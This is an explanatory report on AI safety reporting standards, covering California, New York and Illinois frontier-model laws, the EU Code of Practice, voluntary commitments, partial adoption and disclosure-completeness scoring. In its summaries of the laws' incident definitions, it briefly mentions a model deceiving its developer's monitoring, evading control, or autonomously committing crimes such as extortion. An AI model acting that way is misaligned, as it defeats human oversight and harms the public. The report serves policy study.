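# Partial adoption of AI safety reporting standards and the quality of developers' disclosures

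## What AI developers are asked to report, and what partial adoption means

AI safety reporting is the practice of AI developers disclosing how they test their models for serious dangers and what they do about the dangers they find. It began voluntarily. Several developers started publishing safety policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. California, New York and Illinois have since made part of the practice compulsory through transparency laws for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A reporting standard is any law, code, set of commitments or questionnaire that specifies what a developer should disclose about safety.

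The case for such standards starts from the fact that a developer knows how its model behaved in testing and almost nobody else does. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that reporting can raise awareness of risks, push the industry toward better safety practice, and give policymakers the information they need to choose sensible rules. California's law relies heavily on that last goal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way out of a dilemma for officials, who may entrench bad policy if they regulate too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure generates evidence in the meantime.

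A developer can adopt a reporting standard in part, for example by signing one chapter of a code, or by publishing a policy and later weakening it. Whether the public and regulators learn anything substantive from partial adoption depends on what the developer discloses, which signatures alone don't show.

Most standards single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Because "most capable" is too vague for a legal definition, laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. AGORA,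 an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A pending federal bill uses the same 10^26 figure, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the European Union's safety requirements start at a tenth of that figure, so a company can be subject to the EU's rules but not California's.

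### Four kinds of disclosure

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests its models against the threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, a model reaches one such threshold when it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Most of the frameworks in METR's comparison also include conditions for halting deployment or development.

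Anyone can read a safety framework, so researchers and journalists can compare companies' policies, and rival developers can borrow from them. A regulator may also be able to penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. In California, a large developer that does so faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain.

A model report, also called a system card, model card or transparency report, is the document that a developer releases with a model, covering its capabilities, the tests and the safeguards. The framework sets out what the developer intends to do with its models in general, and the model report records what it did with this one. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues,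 2025) describes this material as immediately useful to government agencies that buy AI, which need it for due diligence, and to businesses that build products on a model, which can adjust their own safety measures to its known weaknesses.

An incident report notifies an authority that something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, reportable events include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports go to a government office, which can look for patterns across companies and alert other agencies. The public sees little of them because California exempts them from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will send anonymised, aggregated information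 to the legislature and the governor once a year.

Another kind of disclosure is the confidential risk summary, which a developer sends to a government but does not publish. Large developers in California must send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries can cover systems not yet released to customers. They are useful only if the recipient can understand them and act on them. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs secure handling of information, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially.

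Researchers disagree somewhat about how much developers should disclose to the public and how much to governments. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training and deployment only to governments, but would also share information on risks, harms and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms and governments have limited staff to look for them.

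### Five forms of partial adoption

Selective adoption means accepting some parts of a reporting standard and declining, ignoring or later dropping others. It comes in at least five forms, illustrated here with invented cases:

1. Signing some chapters: a developer accepts a code's chapter on safety and declines its chapter on copyright.
2. Answering some questions: a developer fills in a questionnaire's items on testing and leaves the items on security blank.
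3. Leaving required items thin: a law requires a developer to describe its use of outside evaluators, and the developer writes that it "engages third parties where appropriate".
4. Adopting a policy and later loosening it: a developer promises to test every new model before release, then narrows the promise to "major" models.
5. Adopting a policy without carrying it out: a developer promises to repeat its tests every six months and stops after the first round.

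Some forms of partial adoption are much easier for outsiders to detect than others. Anyone can see a missing signature or a blank answer. To notice that a policy has become looser, an outsider needs an old copy to compare with the new one, and to find out that nobody ran a promised test, they usually need evidence from inside the company.

A disclosure that tells readers little may still comply with the law. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 observed that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

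A missing signature can also mislead. Kodama and Chen list xAI among the signatories of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and report that Meta declined to sign the Code. Meta must still show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and in principle a company in that position could disclose more to the regulator than a half-hearted signatory does.

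Selective disclosure means publishing favourable or harmless information while leaving out more important information. It is a separate problem from the five forms, and can occur with any of them or on its own. For example, a developer can answer every question in a questionnaire and still choose, for each answer, the test on which its model did best.

### Decoupling

Organisational sociologists studied the gap between official policy and daily work long before AI safety frameworks existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations keep acquiring formal offices, policies and programmes when research so often found that these had little to do with the work. They argued that organisations gain legitimacy, and with it support and resources, by adopting the structures their society regards as proper, whether or not those structures help them do their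 job. But general rules fit particular tasks badly, and close inspection would expose the misfit. Organisations therefore separate their formal structure from their actual work. They keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results, and make inspection ceremonial. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

This is called decoupling, which means a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the result the policy was meant to bring. Meyer and Rowan expected it mostly where outsiders have trouble evaluating an organisation's output. AI safety looks like such a case, because it is hard to observe a catastrophe that a safeguard prevented.

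Not every gap between a company's stated policy and its practice is fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly display confidence in a structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm's response developed locally, without company-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. An AI company whose policy staff publish a testing commitment that its testing team never hears about would be muddling through. The public goes without the test whether or not the gap is intentional, but the remedy differs.

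*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation promises and what it does. For example, a developer might commit to testing each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then release one without running the test. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what an organisation does and what that activity is meant to achieve. A developer might run the promised test, but use a multiple-choice biology quiz that is weak evidence of whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. An auditor who checks only whether developers keep their promises would pass the second developer.

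Bromley and Powell argue that the gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, as growing demands for accountability press organisations to follow their own policies. They say it leads to increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals. An AI company with this problem would have a large safety-documentation staff and revise its framework every year, but its researchers would have less time to find out whether the model is dangerous. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar point about corporate social responsibility, urging researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out such activities to studying how the activities affect society and the environment.

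### A first step or a cheap reputation

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what partial adoption leads to. One view is that it is a first step toward wider adoption. On this view, a developer that has published one model report has already hired the people and built the process, so the next report takes less work. Once several companies have published reports, readers can compare them and notice what each leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure combined with outside verification to produce a "race to the top" in safety practice. Pressure from legislators can also widen adoption. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" that will inform later policy, and the law itself grew partly out of voluntary reporting. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature credits the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best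 practice, but concludes that reporting was still too inconsistent and that the state had to mandate it.

On the cheap-reputation view, partial adoption stalls. If customers, investors and voters cannot tell a thorough adopter from a nominal one, both get about the same credit, and the nominal one does less to earn it, so it has no reason to go further. Worse, its visible activity may persuade lawmakers that the problem is being dealt with. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, documented a corporate precedent. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many large American companies adopted stock buyback programmes under pressure to show that they kept their managers under control. Some carried the programmes out, while others left them largely symbolic. Critics of AI disclosure call the same worry "transparency washing". In response, Bommasani and colleagues want disclosures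 to be public, with a concrete plan for who will analyse them and what decisions will follow.

Developers would publish more documents under either view, so counting them will not show which is right. Disclosures that burden a developer or could hurt it are more informative. The first-step view would gain support if the same developer, from one model to the next, answered more questions in more checkable terms and included unflattering results, or if laggards added items because their rivals had published them. Evidence for the cheap-reputation view would include new adopters continuing to arrive while answers stayed vague, developers loosening commitments just as a model neared the threshold that would oblige them to act, or companies successfully citing their existing disclosures as a reason to reject stricter rules. If reports improve after a new law takes effect, the cause may be the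 law rather than habit. It is also quite possible that each view is right about some companies.

### When a developer has reason to withhold

Developers have legitimate reasons for some omissions. A detailed account of how a model helped testers work with a pathogen could also help an attacker, which Kolt and colleagues call an information hazard. Descriptions of new models or training methods can reveal trade secrets to competitors, and a written record of a known danger may expose the company to liability. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously, which would hurt the public as much as the company. They also mention damage to reputation, which is a motive for withholding information but a weak justification. To reduce that damage, they suggest removing companies' names from some shared reports.

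These reasons for withholding information have limits. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general information about risks without weakening security, that publishing what competitors already know does developers little harm, and that they can give sensitive commercial details to a government able to protect them. They think the industry can disclose much more before it faces hard trade-offs. SB 53 permits redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not permit redactions made only to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment. A developer that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

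That last requirement matters because readers can judge an omission much more easily when the developer discloses it. If a developer writes that it ran a test but gave the results only to the government because they would help an attacker, readers can ask the government whether it received them. If the developer writes nothing, readers cannot tell whether it kept the results secret for security, hid a bad result, or never ran the test.

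### The questions to answer

Someone who has to judge a developer's disclosures, or to design a rule that will produce better ones, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What has the developer agreed to report, and what does the law oblige it to report?
2. How much of that information has it published?
3. Are its statements specific enough for an outsider to find out whether they are true, or whether the developer kept them?
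4. Does the developer do what it reports?
5. Has it changed its commitments since, and did its own account of the revision identify the changes that matter?
6. In fields with a longer history of voluntary standards, what separated the serious adopters from the nominal ones?
7. What has mandatory reporting achieved in other fields?
8. If a requirement has to start small, which items, developers and recipients should come first, and what should trigger its expansion?
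9. Who checks that a disclosure is true, with how much access to the company, and what happens to a developer that reports falsely or not at all?

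## Establishing what a developer has agreed or is obliged to report

A developer's reporting duties come from several sources. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control in 2027 and someone died, the developer would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. It would also have ten days to tell the European Union's AI Office if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Some of these duties are imposed by law, and others apply only because the developer agreed to them. To see what a developer has left out, a reader first needs a table with one row for every item the developer is legally required to report or has agreed to report.

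The table needs columns for the item to be reported, the law or voluntary instrument that covers it, the developer's status, the recipient, and the date the duty begins. The status column needs the most care. "Required" means a law obliges the developer to report, whatever it has signed. "Agreed" means the developer has voluntarily promised to report. "Declined" means the developer turned down a voluntary instrument. The reader then has to check whether a law requires the same information, so as not to mistake a refusal to use a particular form for a refusal to report.

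### Voluntary commitments: Seoul and the White House

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the oldest agreement still worth listing. The companies that signed include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds.

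Under the Seoul text, companies should also be publicly transparent about how they carry all this out, and explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks. But a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should then share the details with "trusted actors", such as its home government, as appropriate. The company itself decides when withholding is justified. No office receives the frameworks or judges whether they are good enough, so the Seoul rows in the table contain little beyond "agreed" and "public".

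*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it is not enforceable in court.

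Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not unintentionally break into technical systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method, but its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the document, these could eventually become part of laws or regulations.

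All the reporting in those four layers goes up the company's own hierarchy, and none goes to the public or a government. The accord's rows therefore list the company's own board in the recipient column. This internal reporting may be useful oversight, but it doesn't make the accord a transparency commitment.

The status column needs more than a yes or a no. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. We can't tell from this whether Microsoft refused, so "not signed" is a safer entry than "declined". Microsoft has no obligations under the accord, because no law requires its four layers as such. By contrast, the AI Act applies to developers even if they stay out of the EU's Code.

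Voluntary questionnaires, such as the one that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima process, also get rows if the developer has answered them.

### Three state laws on one template

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. New York and Illinois use the training compute and revenue thresholds from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the result a de facto national standard. All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

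The duties on large developers differ more than the definitions do:

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework (public) | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
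| Model report (public) | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident report (confidential) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of risk from internal use (confidential) | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
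| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, with a redacted report made public |

The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, which could be the police rather than the office that collects the other reports.

The safety framework has to cover the same ten topics in New York and Illinois, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. California's list is essentially the same, but the difference in verbs could matter. A company can describe how it "approaches" outside evaluation in a sentence of generalities, while the text published by the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the matter. Kodama and Chen, in their guide for laboratory staff,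 also read New York's law as more demanding. Nobody knows yet how much detail the state will require.

Smaller frontier developers have to report much less. Under the New York text, a developer below the revenue threshold must publish a report with each new model, but the report need contain only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must add summaries of risk assessments, as they must under SB 53. A smaller developer can therefore comply fully without publishing any findings about a model's safety, although it must still report critical incidents to the state. A report with only the basic items is not partial adoption for such a company, because it contains everything the law requires.

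Like California, New York and Illinois keep incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public view. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts both from freedom-of-information requests, along with unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. Both states will produce an anonymised annual summary of incidents, as California does, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, so outsiders will be able to confirm which companies accept that the law covers them.

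#### Getting the dates right

Dates are best checked against the statutes, because summaries of these laws disagree. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) dates the state's model reports and incident reports from January 2028, but the enacted text applies that date only to the framework and the audit. The Act's other duties start on its general start date of January 1, 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) likewise gives a 2028 start only for the framework and the audit. During 2027, a large developer's model report must therefore summarise assessments carried out under a safety framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. This gap probably makes little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

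New York's law changed after it passed, so descriptions from 2025 are unreliable. Governor Hochul signed the final version, which repealed and replaced the earlier article, on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

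New York has opened a registration portal, which large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must use by the day the law takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that, under current guidance, the internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. So a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by the end of April, unless the developer has agreed another schedule with the state.

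Federal rules could still change which instrument obliges a developer to report. New York may let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the developer also sends the state copies of its reports. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Either way, the developer would still have to report, and the table would need a new entry in the instrument column.

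### What signing the EU Code does

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with two legally binding articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 applies only to the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

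The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its third chapter, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen. Models on the EU market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

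Signing the Code settles how a developer will show that it complies with its duty to report. The signature neither creates that duty nor proves that the developer has met it. The European Commission (2025) says in its published answers about signing that, for companies that adhere to the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code's measures. These companies get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but a company that opts out of a chapter loses those benefits for that chapter's subject. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, and will have to decide whether to sign each new version of the Code.

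In paragraph 95 of its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission says it expects a company that has not signed the Code to explain how its measures satisfy the Act. It suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with the Code's, item by item, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

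The Commission acknowledged that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place, and it gave signatories some leeway at first. It said that a company that hadn't implemented everything immediately after signing would not necessarily have broken its commitments, and that the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it. Enforcement was also a year away, so a signature from the summer of 2025 was at first better evidence of what a company intended to do than of what it was doing. A table covering that first year should record both the date of signature and the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules.

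#### How much of it the public sees

Most of the reporting under the Code goes to regulators. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The developer has to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive material. Under the Transparency chapter, the developer fills in a standard form on matters such as the model's design, training data and computing power. The AI Office can ask for the form, and companies that build products on the model receive part of it. The chapter encourages the developer to publish this information but does not require it.

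Incident reports are confidential too, but the Code sets exact deadlines for them. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days.

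The Code and the American laws also cover slightly different dangers. Both include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out, and SB 53 adds crimes such as extortion and theft that a model commits autonomously. A developer that uses one framework for both jurisdictions needs to cover all of these dangers.

### xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

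The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the Code in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and notes that xAI will have to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's obligations on transparency and copyright.

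xAI gave its reasons when it announced the decision in July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would therefore sign the safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were deeply harmful to innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta had announced its refusal about two weeks earlier. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures going far beyond the Act, and that Europe was on the wrong path on AI.

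Meta's objection is a better reason for withholding a signature than xAI's. If Meta is right that the Code demands more than the Act, it can coherently decline the Code and comply with the Act by other means, and the gap analysis is where it should defend that choice. xAI objected partly to the Act itself, but leaving two chapters unsigned doesn't change its obligations under the Act. It must still document its models and maintain a copyright policy, and has declined only the Code's way of proving that it does so.

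When a developer takes the other route, outsiders mainly lose a standard to hold it to. Article 55 requires Meta to report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay", while a signatory has accepted a limit of ten days for reporting a death. If both companies reported a death on day twelve, an outsider who learned the dates could say that the signatory was late, but could only argue over whether Meta's delay was "undue". The AI Office might have more precise answers from Meta, but the public has no right to see the gap analysis.

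The public loses less on the two chapters that xAI declined, because it would not normally have seen the completed documentation form. But neither the public nor companies deciding whether to build on Grok can know that xAI answers the same questions in the same format as other developers. The AI Office can make up for some of this by requesting information, but the list of signatures doesn't show whether it has requested any from xAI or Meta.

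### Separate compliance documents

For several years, a developer's safety framework was a single voluntary document. Some developers now publish two, one for legal compliance and one voluntary. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces the catastrophic risks that the law covers, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require. OpenAI also publishes a compliance document alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

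There are decent reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the document SB 53 requires. A company may want to try out ambitious or experimental commitments without making each one a legal liability, and a regulator may prefer a document organised around the statute. If SB 53 made every sentence of a voluntary policy enforceable, lawyers would probably remove those commitments.

But a reader now has to check which document contains a given promise. California can penalise a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company promises in its voluntary policy to have outsiders test every new model, but writes in its compliance framework that it uses outside testers where appropriate. If it then releases a model with no outside test, it has broken the first promise but may have kept the second. New York and Illinois, like California, also require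 a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, and a company could argue that this doesn't apply to a policy it calls voluntary.

That argument might fail. The New York and Illinois laws define a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary safety policy seems to fit that definition whatever its title. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and that ban isn't limited to one document. It is unclear whether a state would succeed with either point. Until this is settled, it makes sense to give the voluntary policy and the compliance framework separate rows, note which commitments appear in only one, and treat a commitment that appears only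 in the voluntary policy as "agreed" rather than "required".

### The table for xAI and Anthropic

The table below applies this to xAI and, for contrast, to Anthropic, which signed the whole Code. Kodama and Chen list both companies as subject to California and EU law. Both also count as large developers. xAI qualifies because the revenue test includes affiliates, and in 2025 it merged with the social network X, whose revenue is well above $500 million.

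| Item | Instrument | xAI | Anthropic | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul commitments | Agreed | Agreed | Public | February 2025 |
| Safety framework, with reasons for material changes | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Required | Required | Public | January 2026 (California), 2027 (New York), 2028 (Illinois) |
| Model report with risk assessments | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Required | Required | Public | January 2026 (California), 2027 (others) |
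| Critical incident reports | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Required | Required | State authorities | January 2026 (California), 2027 (others) |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Required | Required | State authorities | January 2026 (California), 2027 (others) |
| Ownership statement | RAISE, SB 315 | Required | Required | State authorities | January 2027 |
| Independent audit report | SB 315 | Required | Required | Public, with redactions | January 2028 |
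| Evidence of how it manages systemic risk | AI Act, Article 55 | Required; agreed to the Code's method | Required; agreed to the Code's method | AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | August 2025 |
| Serious incident reports | AI Act, Article 55 | Required; agreed to the Code's deadlines | Required; agreed to the Code's deadlines | AI Office | August 2025 |
| Model documentation | AI Act, Article 53 | Required; declined the Code's method | Required; agreed to the Code's method | AI Office on request; companies building on the model | August 2025 |
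| Copyright policy | AI Act, Article 53 | Required; declined the Code's method | Required; agreed to the Code's method | AI Office, if it asks | August 2025 |
| Summary of training data | AI Act, Article 53 | Required | Required | Public | August 2025 |
| Findings of internal and outside reviewers | White House accord | Agreed | Agreed | The company's own board | September 2026 |

xAI and Anthropic differ in only two of the thirteen rows, and neither is mainly about catastrophic risk. Although xAI signed only one of the three chapters, on paper it owes the public and regulators the same safety information as Anthropic does. If xAI turns out to disclose less, the chapters it didn't sign do little to explain why.

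A column for Meta would show the same promises in Seoul and at the White House, and the same American laws if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. But Meta declined the Code's method for systemic risk and serious incidents, as well as for documentation and copyright. The first two refusals matter more for safety than the two it shares with xAI, because they remove the agreed deadlines and format from the part of the AI Act that covers the most dangerous models.

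The entries also differ in how long they will last. xAI may withdraw from the safety chapter at any time, but it would still have to satisfy the AI Office under Article 55, and its American duties would not change. No law would hold it to the particular terms of the Seoul commitments or the White House accord if it withdrew from them. The "agreed" entries are therefore the ones to recheck before relying on an old copy of the table.

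## Scoring how much of the requested information is published

A completeness score is the share of the information requested under a standard that a developer has published. A reader can calculate it from the table of duties by counting how many public rows the developer has published information for. The score has to exclude confidential rows, because an outsider can't tell whether an incident report was sent to California or never written. Two careful scorers can get very different percentages from the same documents, because it is hard to decide what counts as an item and what counts as an answer.

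### Building a score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a comparison by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, is the best-documented score of how completely AI developers disclose information. ("Foundation model" means roughly what the laws call a general-purpose model.) Its latest edition came out in December 2025, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built.

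The scoring starts with a list of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern what happens after release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer.

A company gets one point or none for each indicator, so its score depends heavily on how strict the rules are. In earlier editions, any clear description of several capabilities earned the capabilities point, even if it was incomplete. In the 2025 edition, the developer must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. If only a cloud provider knows how much energy a training run used, the developer can still earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is fair to the developer, but it means that a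 score of 95 doesn't show that the developer disclosed 95 of the requested facts.

Seven companies wrote their own reports against the indicators. For six others, the team searched public documents, and an AI agent searched in parallel. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. Any score like this will therefore count some information as missing when it was published but not found. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

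Finally, the companies saw their draft scores and could reply. They clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points, from about 31 to about 41.

### The denominator problem

When developers adopt only part of a reporting standard, their scores depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose a standard has 60 items in three chapters. Developer A adopts only the safety chapter, and developer B adopts all three.

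| Items published | Safety (20 items) | Documentation (25 items) | Copyright (15 items) | Share of adopted chapters | Share of whole standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 18 | Not adopted | Not adopted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Developer B | 12 | 21 | 3 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

B publishes twice as much of the requested information as A, although A publishes a larger share of what it promised. Both of A's percentages are correct, but its press office will quote the higher one, 90%.

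Scoring only the adopted part also rewards withdrawal. If B withdraws from the copyright chapter, its score on the chapters it still adopts rises from 60% to 73% (33 of 45 items), although it has published nothing new. Scoring against the whole standard is therefore the better default, with the score on the adopted part shown next to it to measure whether the developer does what it agreed to do. Where a law requires the information anyway, leaving a declined chapter out of the denominator is a mistake.

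Even a score out of the whole standard can be the wrong measure for a reader who cares about only part of it. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should prefer A, which published 18 safety items to B's 12. Among real companies, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 in the 2025 index, and OpenAI scored 35. But on the 17 indicators that cover risks, safeguards built into the model, and monitoring after release, the published subscores add up to 12 points for OpenAI and 10 for Writer. Writer's lead comes mostly from what it disclosed about data, computing power and customers. xAI scored zero on all 17. Its 14 points overall include one for publishing terms of use and one for a change log, which every company in the index earned.

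Scoring is also harder when some questions don't apply to a developer. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) used 242 metrics to score the training-data summaries required by the EU's AI Act, which have an official template. They allowed half points and gave more weight to important questions. They counted optional questions, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, and dropped inapplicable ones, so a developer that used no synthetic data lost nothing by leaving those fields empty. Bria AI, which says it trained only on licensed data, had relatively little to disclose and scored 87% for transparency. These choices are sensible, but they mean that summaries are scored out of different totals. They also make blanks ambiguous, because an empty field could mean that the question doesn't apply or that the developer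 didn't answer it. Blankvoort and colleagues therefore advise developers to state explicitly when a question doesn't apply.

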